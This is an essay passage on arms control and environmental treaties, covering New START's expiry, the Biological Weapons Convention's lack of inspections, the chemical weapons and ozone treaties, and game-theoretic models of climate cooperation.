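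Burr and Montford's documents suggest that the two sides were divided by more than the number of inspections. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", the same obstacle that had troubled the 1946 negotiations. In Washington, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing, and their opposition could have defeated any treaty in the Senate. A ban that still allowed underground tests suited both sides. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that it removed the need for on-site inspections. It also let the weapons laboratories keep testing. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty once Kennedy had accepted their conditions on further testing and better monitoring.

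Poor detection was a real obstacle to a comprehensive test ban in 1963, but it cannot explain why the next thirty years passed without one. Richards and Zavales found that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as American officials had demanded in 1963. The network proposed in 1958, but never built, would have done about ten times better. Yet in 1974 the superpowers agreed only to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons. The United States did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

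The partial ban nevertheless ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. Some underground tests leaked radioactive debris. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" under which Washington and Moscow did not publicly accuse each other of such technical violations.

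### Counting missiles and then warheads

When the superpowers limited the weapons themselves, they again began with what they could check from outside. In 1972 they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, because reconnaissance satellites could count silos and submarines. They also signed a treaty restricting missile defences, which was broadly consistent with Wiesner and York's argument. But satellites could not show how many warheads were inside a missile, and both sides were learning to fit several on each one. Counting warheads required inspectors. Moscow accepted them in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. Admitting inspectors to a base required no new technology, so this was a change of political will.

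New START, which took effect in February 2011, was the last of these treaties. It allowed the United States and Russia to each deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Each could own up to 800 launchers, including those not in use, which kept either side from quickly deploying many more weapons from storage. Each side could inspect the other's forces up to 18 times a year, and in some inspections it picked a missile and counted the warheads on it. They also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and condition of their forces.

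The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen by 83 per cent, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, their running tally, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) note that officials often credit recent agreements for the decline, although most of the cuts came in the 1990s. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. In *World nuclear forces*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number available for military use, now 9,745, rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row.

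### How New START ended

New START expired on 5 February 2026, after poor relations between the United States and Russia had undermined it for years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed. In 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, demanding that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that future talks cover the British and French arsenals. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded by doing the same.

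Both governments said they would still respect the limits, and they seem largely to have done so. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. American officials reached that judgement using satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors in Russia. These three years are some evidence that limits can hold without on-site inspection. But both countries had planned their forces around the treaty long before, and each could still watch the other's silos and submarines from space. Once those plans change, restraint is harder to sustain without inspections.

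In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits, without verification, for one more year after the treaty expired. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but the deadline passed without an agreement. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Trump ultimately turned down the Russian offer, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

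American officials wanted a three-way deal because a treaty with Russia alone does not restrain China, which is expanding its arsenal and has about 620 warheads. But China has little reason to join, since the United States has about 5,000 and Russia about 5,400. If all three froze their arsenals today, China would be left with roughly an eighth of the American total, while applying the old ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads to all three would leave China room to expand for years. Neither formula appeals to all three governments, and by insisting on a three-way deal, the United States gave up a two-way limit that Russia was still offering.

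Verification made the earlier limits possible but could not keep them in force. New START ended because Russia tied arms control to the war in Ukraine and the United States wanted a different treaty, not because anyone had found a way to hide warheads. The Federation of American Scientists describes this as the end of "compartmentalized" arms control, in which the two governments kept nuclear talks separate from their other disputes. One of its researchers has proposed replacing inspections with satellites, which states would use to verify one another's launchers and bombers. States would no longer have to admit rival inspectors, but they would still have to agree on limits to verify.

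### Deployments and talks since the treaty lapsed

Both countries could now expand their deployed arsenals quickly because they hold many warheads in storage. Loading bombers would be quickest, and the United States could do it within days or weeks. Putting more warheads on its submarines would take months. If both countries loaded everything they could, which the Federation thinks highly unlikely, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. In 2025 Congress approved $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the navy had closed to comply with New START, with work allowed from March 2026.

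Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia now deploys 1,796 long-range warheads and the United States 1,670. Both figures exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550, but neither is evidence of a build-up since February. They are higher because the estimates include weapons stored at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. Without data exchanges, though, each government will find it harder to tell whether the other has started loading more warheads, and its planners will tend to assume that it has.

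Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in September 2026 that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. In the two sentences on nuclear weapons in their joint declaration, they repeated an old pledge that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). They set no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

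The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result useful but "woefully insufficient". The same three countries, with Britain and France, had made much the same statement about nuclear war in 2022. The five have held regular talks since 2010 but have not agreed on any limits. The Association wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START. As of December 2026, the United States was not negotiating with either Russia or China.

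## The biological weapons ban and its lack of inspections

While the superpowers were learning to count each other's missiles, they also agreed to a ban on biological weapons that provides for no inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and 189 states belonged to it at the start of 2026. Almost everyone finds the deliberate spread of disease repugnant, and no government claims a right to do it. The convention's record is therefore some guide to how well a strong moral norm restrains states that cannot check on one another.

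### Why the United States gave up its weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defensive research. Nixon (1969) explained in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He also backed a British draft treaty that only Canada had supported until then.

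His advisers also had practical reasons. The United States could already deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and many officials doubted that commanders could rely on a weapon that acts slowly and depends on the weather. Biological weapons were also far cheaper than nuclear ones, so by developing them the United States risked showing poorer countries how to threaten it. By this reasoning, the country was better off without the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so it faced no dilemma and could give them up without waiting for a treaty.

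### Why the treaty had no inspectors

A government that sees little military value in a weapon will not worry much about rivals who cheat. CBW Events, a project that reports on the convention's meetings, explains that many governments thought a biological ban, unlike a chemical one, did not need intrusive verification and so could be concluded quickly. The Soviet Union would have refused inspectors anyway. According to *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (2019), it would not consider on-site verification of any kind before 1986.

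Inspections would also have been difficult, because laboratories that make vaccines use much the same equipment and organisms as laboratories that make weapons. The convention therefore bans agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so whether a laboratory is legal can depend on what its owners intend. The same difficulty had led the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants to propose international ownership of uranium, a solution with no equivalent for microbes.

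The treaty was nevertheless weaker than it had to be. Sims (2001), in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, describes how American and Soviet negotiators "gutted" the British draft between April and August 1971. They removed the explicit ban on using the weapons, every mention of research, and a provision for the UN Secretary-General to investigate some alleged breaches. Sims thinks Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to get almost any treaty quickly so that they could finish the missile talks. When the two governments presented their identical texts, no other Western state would co-sponsor the American one until some of its weaknesses were fixed.

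A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Alva Myrdal of Sweden led a failed attempt to keep the veto out of the fact-finding stage. No state used the procedure until 2022, when Russia complained about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine and only China voted with it.

### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty documents. Soon after signing, it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which Soviet leaders set up in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

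In April 1979 an accident at a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed an illegal trade in contaminated meat. American officials did not believe them, partly because defectors described an illness of the lungs, which suggested that the victims had inhaled the spores. By 1981 the United States had formally asked the Soviet Union for an explanation three times and received the same answer each time. The United States could have called a meeting of experts from all the member states, a procedure they had agreed on in 1980, but it never did. Sims counts this among the convention's missed opportunities.

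Without access to the site, even specialists could not determine what had caused the outbreak. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the American government to renounce biological weapons, thought for years that the meat story was plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then took a team to the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military facility on a single day.

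Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, revealed the larger secret when he defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four of the organisation's sites in January 1991 and left convinced that their hosts were lying. Yeltsin admitted the following year that the programme existed and ordered its closure. Russia also agreed to further visits, but these petered out in the mid-1990s before any outsider had seen the main military laboratories. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, writes that the programme "supposedly" closed in 1992. Since 2021 American officials have said publicly that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

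### What the Soviet Union stood to gain

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, emigrated to the United States in 1992 and later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. They knew how easily they were hiding their own programme, and the treaty gave them no way to check on the American one. Alibek changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites with a Soviet team and found them derelict or converted to peaceful work.

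If the Soviet leadership shared Alibek's belief, the violation arose from an assurance problem. Nixon's renunciation did not reassure Soviet leaders, who could not verify it. A few visits in the 1970s might have reassured them.

Alibek's account cannot explain everything, and he had an obvious reason to present his past work as defensive. Prominent Soviet scientists had also told the leadership that the new molecular biology had great military promise, and a secret arsenal is more useful against a country that has given up its own. A government that thinks this way is in a prisoner's dilemma, where proof that its rival is complying makes cheating more attractive. Fear and ambition probably both played a part, and the published evidence does not show which mattered more. Inspectors would have reduced the fear, but they could have curbed the ambition only if cheating had been likely to be exposed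 and to bring serious consequences.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Soviet admission and the 1991 Gulf War revived interest in verification. After the war the Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq, including a system to stop its pharmaceutical industry from diverting resources to weapons. Sims reports that the American delegation prevented a Swedish diplomat who worked with the inspectors from telling the convention's members what the inspections were finding. In 1995, after comparing Iraq's imports of laboratory supplies with its civilian needs, the inspectors got Iraq to admit to an offensive programme. This is the best evidence that inspection can uncover biological weapons. But Iraq had lost a war and could not easily refuse inspections, and it revealed much of the detail only after a senior official defected.

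Members of the convention began negotiating a protocol in 1995. In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise under which states would declare their most relevant facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. All 56 participating countries had to agree. The new Bush administration reviewed the text, found 37 serious problems and rejected it in July.

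According to NTI's summary, American officials argued that the protocol would expose trade secrets and legitimate defensive research without stopping a determined cheat. Critics added that a clean report might give false assurance. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would deter cheats by making them more likely to be caught, and that the protocol struck a reasonable balance.

Some invented numbers show how both sides could be partly right. Suppose that a visit exposes a real weapons programme 30 per cent of the time and wrongly casts suspicion on an honest laboratory 5 per cent of the time. If three of a hundred laboratories are illegal, one visit to each will expose about one of them and cast suspicion on about five honest ones. A government that puts the chance that a particular site is illegal at 20 per cent should lower it only to about 16 per cent after a clean visit, so taking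 that visit as proof of innocence would give false assurance. But a cheat that expected three such visits would face a 66 per cent chance of exposure if each visit had an independent chance of catching it. More visits would add little if the same trick would fool every team.

The argument about trade secrets was weaker. The United States had already accepted inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, which covered many of the same facilities. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg of the Federation of American Scientists told Congress that the new text protected confidential information better. She also said that it had weak points largely because American negotiators had asked for them. Sims's answer to the charge of ineffectiveness was less convincing. He said that critics were applying the wrong standard because the text was never meant to be a verification protocol, which concedes much of the charge.

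The United States had more to lose from inspection visits than most countries because it had a large biotechnology industry and did secret defence work. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American researchers had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said the project was legal because its purpose was defensive, but a foreign inspector would have had to take their word for it.

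Some 40 to 50 states favoured the protocol and could have adopted it among themselves. Sims urged them to do so, while accepting that Russia and China were unlikely to sign if the United States did not. Without those three countries, the protocol would have bound mainly states that nobody suspected of violating the ban, and its supporters abandoned it.

### The working group of 2022–2026

The members did not formally return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group covers seven topics, from scientific developments to finance, and every member has a veto. It meant to finish in December 2025 but did not. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that was supposed to act on the group's recommendations.

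By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that even the formally agreed paragraphs are not binding until the whole report is adopted. The draft would create one body to review science and another to organise international assistance. On verification, it would create only another working group, which could consider legally binding measures. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch diplomat who drafted the group's list of topics kept them general to avoid prescribing too much of what the experts should discuss.

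Much of the remaining dispute concerns trade. Countries that import biological equipment want a way to challenge refusals to sell it to them, while exporters want sole control over those decisions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists this among the most contested issues. Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in earlier sessions. In August the United States also questioned language about legally binding verification and opposed letting outside donors such as the European Union pay for assistance.

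The American position is unclear. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, doubts that AI alone could close the verification gap but sees the speech as a useful shift by a government that had long resisted such proposals. The Trench is more sceptical. American officials submitted no working paper, and at a side event in December they talked at length about uses of AI but barely mentioned verification.

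The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the convention still had no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

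### The chemical ban, which has inspectors

Negotiators took until 1993 to finish the Chemical Weapons Convention, largely because they insisted on verification. It took effect in 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects military sites and chemical plants. Its task is easier in one respect than inspecting for biological weapons would be, because a chemical arsenal usually runs to many tonnes and inspectors can weigh it. Eight states declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors verified their destruction, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, years after the original deadline.

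Inspectors can verify that a stockpile has been destroyed only if they know it exists. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a nerve-agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces later used chlorine and nerve agent. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The following year, a nerve agent that no state had declared poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, and in 2020 a similar one poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Western governments blamed Russia, which denied both attacks. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

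### What the norm did and what inspectors added

CBW Events credits the biological convention with a major part in keeping the weapons less widespread than many people had feared, which it calls an "underlying success". This is plausible but hard to prove, because many armies may have done without the weapons for the reasons that persuaded Nixon's advisers. Britain, France and Canada had closed their programmes in the 1950s, well before the treaty. The norm's clearest effect was to drive violators into secrecy. A government that must hide a weapon cannot openly threaten anyone with it, so the weapon loses much of its value as a deterrent. Even so, the largest biological weapons programme in history flourished after the ban, and South Africa, also a member, ran a smaller one in the 1980s.

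The chemical inspectors produced a verified count of weapons destroyed, which the norm could not do, though the two largest owners had already decided to get rid of most of theirs. Inspectors also made lying harder. The Soviet account of Sverdlovsk remained the official one for 13 years. When a nerve agent killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government within seven months.

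Russia then used its Security Council veto to end the investigators' mandate. Members of the chemical convention, who can decide by a two-thirds vote, responded in 2018 by giving the OPCW the power to name the culprits itself. They imposed mild penalties, suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021 and declining to re-elect Russia to the organisation's executive council in 2023.

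## The ozone treaty and the climate treaties

Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, a country that stays out loses trade with those that have joined. This is a much heavier penalty than the loss of votes and seats under the chemical weapons ban. Members have hardly ever had to carry out the threat, because every country has joined. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, reports that members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Nearly every country has also joined the climate treaties, yet greenhouse gas emissions were still rising in 2024. Free riding is tempting in both cases because a country bears only a small part of the harm its own gases do.

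### What the Montreal Protocol offered and threatened

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart. This releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from radiation that causes skin cancer. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely.

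Members of the ozone treaty may not trade CFCs with countries outside it. They also agreed to stop importing products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, from those countries. A manufacturer in a country that stayed out would therefore lose its best export markets.

Poorer countries got an extra ten years to make the cuts. China and India still refused to join, since they had caused little of the damage and wanted cheap refrigerators, so in 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that manages the fund, and United Nations agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left unspent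 from earlier years.

The United States, the largest user of CFCs, needed no inducement to cut them. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cites official estimates from the 1980s that the treaty would bring the country benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Had the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. These estimates depend on cancer forecasts spanning many decades, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the forecasts contained large errors. As when Nixon renounced biological weapons, the United States was better off acting regardless of what other countries did.

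### Why each country joined once enough others had

Most countries had less to gain than the United States. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade ban turned their prisoner's dilemma into a game with a tipping point.

Suppose, for example, that a hundred countries trade with one another in refrigerators and similar goods, and that trade with each partner is worth 0.2 units to a country. Giving up CFCs costs a country 6 units more than the benefit it gets from its own cuts. Without a trade ban, every country stays out. With a ban, a country that joins loses its trade with everyone outside, and a country that stays out loses its trade with everyone inside. If 50 others have joined, joining costs 15.8 units (6 for the cuts and 9.8 for lost trade with the 49 countries outside), while staying out costs only 10. If 80 have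 joined, joining costs 9.8 and staying out costs 16. Once 65 others have joined, joining is the better choice for each remaining country, and every new member makes it more attractive to the rest.

The result is an assurance problem with two equilibria, one in which every state joins and one in which none does. The negotiators therefore needed enough states to join that the rest would want to join too. They wrote that the treaty would take effect only when at least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so a state could sign early without risking being shut out of most of the world's trade.

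Such a threat works only if members would carry it out. Countries often hesitate to impose trade sanctions because doing so hurts their own consumers. Barrett points out that this ban was more believable, since without it CFC factories would have moved to countries outside the treaty and undercut the members' own firms. Duncan Brack, in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996), reports that South Korea at first expanded its CFC production, then joined when it saw that it could lose its export markets. How many other countries joined because of the ban is hard to measure, since a successful threat leaves little evidence. Financial assistance also mattered, especially for China and India.

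### The industry's substitutes

Only regulation could create a market for CFC replacements, because customers would not pay more for a new gas while rivals sold the old one cheaply. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when the American government seemed unlikely to impose further regulation. In 1986 DuPont said that it could have replacements ready in about five years if there was a market for them. This history conflicts with a popular account that the treaty succeeded because the chemical industry had already invented replacements. DuPont stood to gain from regulation, since a large company with a strong research department could expect to earn more from new chemicals than from an old commodity.

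Some industries found replacements that the chemical companies did not sell. Electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards with water or to make boards that needed no cleaning, and some saved money as a result. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives much of the credit to the treaty's expert panels. On these panels, engineers from the industries that used CFCs compared methods and reported what was feasible, and governments tightened the limits in response.

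The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler are more sceptical about the treaty. In a 1997 study of CFC emissions in the late 1980s, they found that the pattern of cuts fitted what countries would have chosen for themselves, with richer countries cutting more. They concluded that the original agreement may have been largely symbolic. Their evidence is persuasive for the first years and for rich countries, but it cannot explain why China and India, whose use of CFCs was growing every year, later gave them up. Substitutes made the phase-out affordable, and companies brought most of them to market because they expected regulation. The treaty then spread the substitutes to countries that would otherwise have waited.

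Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), used as substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, the ozone treaty's members agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs too, with the same kinds of funding and delays for poorer countries and a trade ban from 2033. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The ozone treaty has thus become one of the more effective climate treaties, though for a group of gases that industry can replace.

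### The illegal CFC-11

Every member was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012, which meant that somebody was making it secretly. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found 18 companies in China that admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China.

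Chinese officials inspected factories and closed illegal plants. Montzka's team found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly the level of 2008–2012. The damage was probably slight, since the extra gas had done very little to the ozone layer by 2019, according to *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*. But foam releases its gas slowly. If most of the illegal CFC-11 went into foam, production must have been about six times the extra emissions, which would delay ozone recovery by about two years.

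Scientists detected the cheating without any inspector entering China, much as drifting fallout revealed atmospheric nuclear tests. Stopping it was also easier than stopping Biopreparat would have been, since the cheats were private firms and the Chinese government gained little by protecting them. But scientists could trace the gas only because monitoring stations were nearby, and they never found the source of the rest of the increase. In November 2026 members of the treaty discussed putting stations in regions that have few, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on the terms for host countries. They also have yet to explain why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can account for.

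### When the ozone layer will recover

If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

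The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributes its size to unusual weather and says the long-term recovery is on track. The hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still held as much ozone-depleting gas as in 2000.

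A loophole in the treaty may delay recovery more than the illegal CFC-11 did. Factories may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, estimate that these emissions could set back recovery in the middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11). They also found that about 3.6 per cent now escapes and that feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that members put off a decision on feedstocks at their November 2025 meeting.

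### Why climate treaties tend to be small or shallow

Barrett had published a gloomier theory in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He asked how many countries would join and stay in a treaty if the only penalty for leaving was that the remaining members would adjust their own efforts. He found that a treaty can attract many members only when countries would gain little by cooperating.

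A simplified version of the model has a hundred identical countries. A country that cuts its emissions pays a cost *c* and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Since *c* is more than 1, no country cuts alone. A group of *k* members gains from cutting together only if *k* is at least *c*, because each member receives *k* and pays *c*.

Suppose that *c* is 2.5. Three countries form a treaty, and each gains 0.5. If one leaves, each of the other two would get 2 at a cost of 2.5, so they stop cutting and everybody gets nothing. The threat of collapse keeps all three in. A fourth member would not face that threat, because the other three would carry on without it. It would get 3 outside the treaty and only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 inside. The treaty therefore stays at three members, although each country would gain 97.5 if all hundred took part.

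Now suppose that *c* is 89.5. By the same reasoning, the treaty has 90 members, since 89 would give up. The treaty is this large because cooperation is barely worth the cost. Even full cooperation would now gain each country only 10.5, and each member of the 90-country treaty again gains just 0.5.

In later work, Barrett modeled treaties in which negotiators choose how much to ask of each member. They can get nearly every country to join if they ask for little. Members enforce the treaty by threatening to relax their own efforts if somebody cheats, but the more they gain from those efforts, the less they want to carry out the threat. A threat to cut back slightly is more believable, but it deters cheating only when there is little to gain from it. Governments therefore have to choose between a treaty that asks a lot of a few countries and one that asks a little of many.

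The model leaves out much, including differences between countries, reputation and links to other issues. The Montreal Protocol avoided the poor outcome it predicts by restricting trade with non-members. A similar penalty is harder to apply to carbon dioxide, because producers burn fossil fuel to make nearly all goods, whereas only a few kinds contained CFCs. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside a climate agreement. In his simulations, tariffs of a few per cent were enough to hold together a large club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but much higher carbon prices were harder to sustain. In 2026 the European Union introduced a narrower measure, a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods.

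### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was an attempt at a fairly deep treaty. Industrial countries promised to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, while developing countries had no limits. Sunstein cites an estimate that the protocol would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton never submitted the protocol for ratification, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

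A member that missed its Kyoto target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. It could avoid this by refusing a target for that period or by leaving the treaty. Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving, and faced no penalty. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part to the end had complied, nine of them by buying credits from abroad. Much of this was luck, since the collapse of heavy industry in the former communist countries had put them below their targets before the treaty was signed. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 50 per cent higher in 2012 than in 1990.

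Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge and revises it every five years. The common aim is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Countries must report on their progress, but they face no penalty for missing their pledges. Nearly every country joined, as Barrett's theory would predict for a treaty that requires only what each is willing to offer. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the other members could do little about it.

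The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* put global greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 at the equivalent of 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 2.3 per cent more than in 2023. Only about a third of the parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted new pledges for 2035 by the end of September 2025. The report projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries kept all their pledges, and 2.8°C under the policies then in force. The agency puts the warming expected when governments adopted the agreement at 3 to 3.5°C. Nobody knows how much of the improvement is due to the agreement, because clean energy became much cheaper over the same years.

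### Two experiments with a shared loss

Gradual damage gives each country a reason to leave the work to others. Countries might act differently if everyone could see that a shared effort of a known size would prevent a catastrophe. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this idea in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). They gave each member of 30 six-person groups €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If a group had paid in at least €120 by the end, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

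A player who paid a fair share of €2 a round would finish with €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid, each player would keep an average of €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. Cooperation was clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk, and even there a player who expected the others to fall short was better off paying nothing.

| Chance of losing everything | Groups that reached €120 | Average paid in per group |
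|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 5 of 10 | €118 |
| 50 per cent | 1 of 10 | €92 |
| 10 per cent | 0 of 10 | €73 |

Even at the highest risk, half of the groups could not coordinate to reach a known target. Most members of the failed groups paid a good deal, but the groups fell a few euros short after some players held back early and others would not make up the difference.

Real governments do not know the target. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg examined this difficulty in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player had ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each player in the group. If a group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Players could first propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

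When players knew the threshold, most groups reached it. It made little difference if the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, most groups contributed fewer than 100, which made the loss certain.

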